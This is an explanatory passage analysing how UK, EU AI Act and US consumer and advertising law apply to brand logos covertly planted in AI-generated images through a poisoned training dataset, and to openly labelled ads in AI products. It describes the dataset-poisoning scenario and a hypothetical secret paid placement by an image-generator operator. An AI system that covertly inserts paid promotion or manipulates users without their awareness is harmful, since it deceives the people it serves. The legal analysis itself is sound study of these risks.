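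The advertising industry's own code requires marketing to be obviously identifiable as such. The shop's page meets this requirement for the bags, but the code was not written for a second advertiser whose logo is hidden in the picture and whose identity the shop doesn't know.

British broadcasting rules prohibit techniques that could influence viewers without their being "aware, or fully aware" of what has happened. This unusually broad wording could cover a visible logo that viewers overlook, as well as a message flashed too quickly to see. But the duty falls on broadcasters, and it is hard to argue that a broadcaster showing a generated picture in good faith has used such a technique.

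### The EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive, techniques to distort people's behaviour. Because this is a prohibition, labelling the content would not necessarily make a banned system lawful. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines list images hidden within other visual content as an example of a subliminal technique, and a planted logo seems close to that.

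The other conditions are much harder to meet. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. Choosing a different soft drink would not normally count as significant harm. A planted logo for a dangerous product or a fraudulent investment would more plausibly meet these conditions.

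The article also concerns placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it. A dataset is not an AI system, so the company and specialist could argue that they have done none of these things. The argument would be weaker if they distributed a finished model that draws the logo.

Article 50 requires providers to mark generated images so that machines can detect that they are artificial. Professional users must disclose deepfakes, which include generated images of existing people, objects or places that would falsely appear authentic. These transparency rules generally took effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year gave providers of existing generators a few more months to meet the marking requirement.

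If the shop generated a realistic picture itself, it might therefore have to say that the picture was artificial, but it would not have to say that anyone had paid for the emblem on the cup. The label "made with AI" could even lead viewers to think the software had added the emblem at random.

### Arguments for coverage and for a gap

There is a case that existing consumer law covers planted logos, because the company paid for promotion, knew it was hidden and chose a method that kept everyone else from disclosing it. If the ignorance of the hobbyist and shop also excused the company, a business could avoid disclosure by having people unknowingly spread its advertising. The EU and UK rules on hidden commercial purposes are general enough to prevent that, and so is section 5 in the United States.

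Most disclosure rules are written for advertisers who deal with whoever publishes the advertisement. Someone who publishes a picture with a planted logo has no such arrangement to disclose, and the company may not know which pictures contain its logo or where they have appeared. General consumer rules can apply to the company, but usually only if the logo is likely to affect people's decisions. Research on brand exposure suggests this effect would be small or possibly absent.

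If the company relied on that research, it would have to make the awkward argument that the advertising it paid for was probably worthless. Its payment shows that it expected some benefit, but doesn't prove that consumers were likely to act differently. Regulators would also have to discover the payment first, and a logo alone isn't proof of payment, because unattacked models also draw brands that nobody requested.

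A disclosure on the dataset's page would solve only part of the problem. The hobbyist could then avoid the dataset or warn others about it. But if the hobbyist used it anyway and said nothing, the shop and its customers still wouldn't know that the company was involved.

### Advertising with a label

Companies that openly sell advertising in AI products avoid most of these difficulties, because the business that shows the advertisement also receives the payment. Google began showing advertisements labelled "Sponsored" in its AI-written search summaries in 2024. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for some users in the United States. It said the advertisements would be labelled, separate from the answers, and have no influence on them.

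Both arrangements put the advertisement in a separate space. Product placement inside a generated picture would be harder to label, because people can copy the picture to another site without the notice. No major image generator appears to sell such placements openly. A secret agreement would be hard to tell from brand bias by looking at the pictures, but it would be a simpler legal case than the poisoned dataset, because the operator would have been paid and would know about the promotion.

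An advertiser may also lose little by disclosing a placement. Babin and colleagues found that disclosure made people more likely to remember a product placement and didn't significantly reduce its persuasive effect. Their evidence comes from conventional brand placements, so people might react differently to a brand in a picture they had requested themselves.
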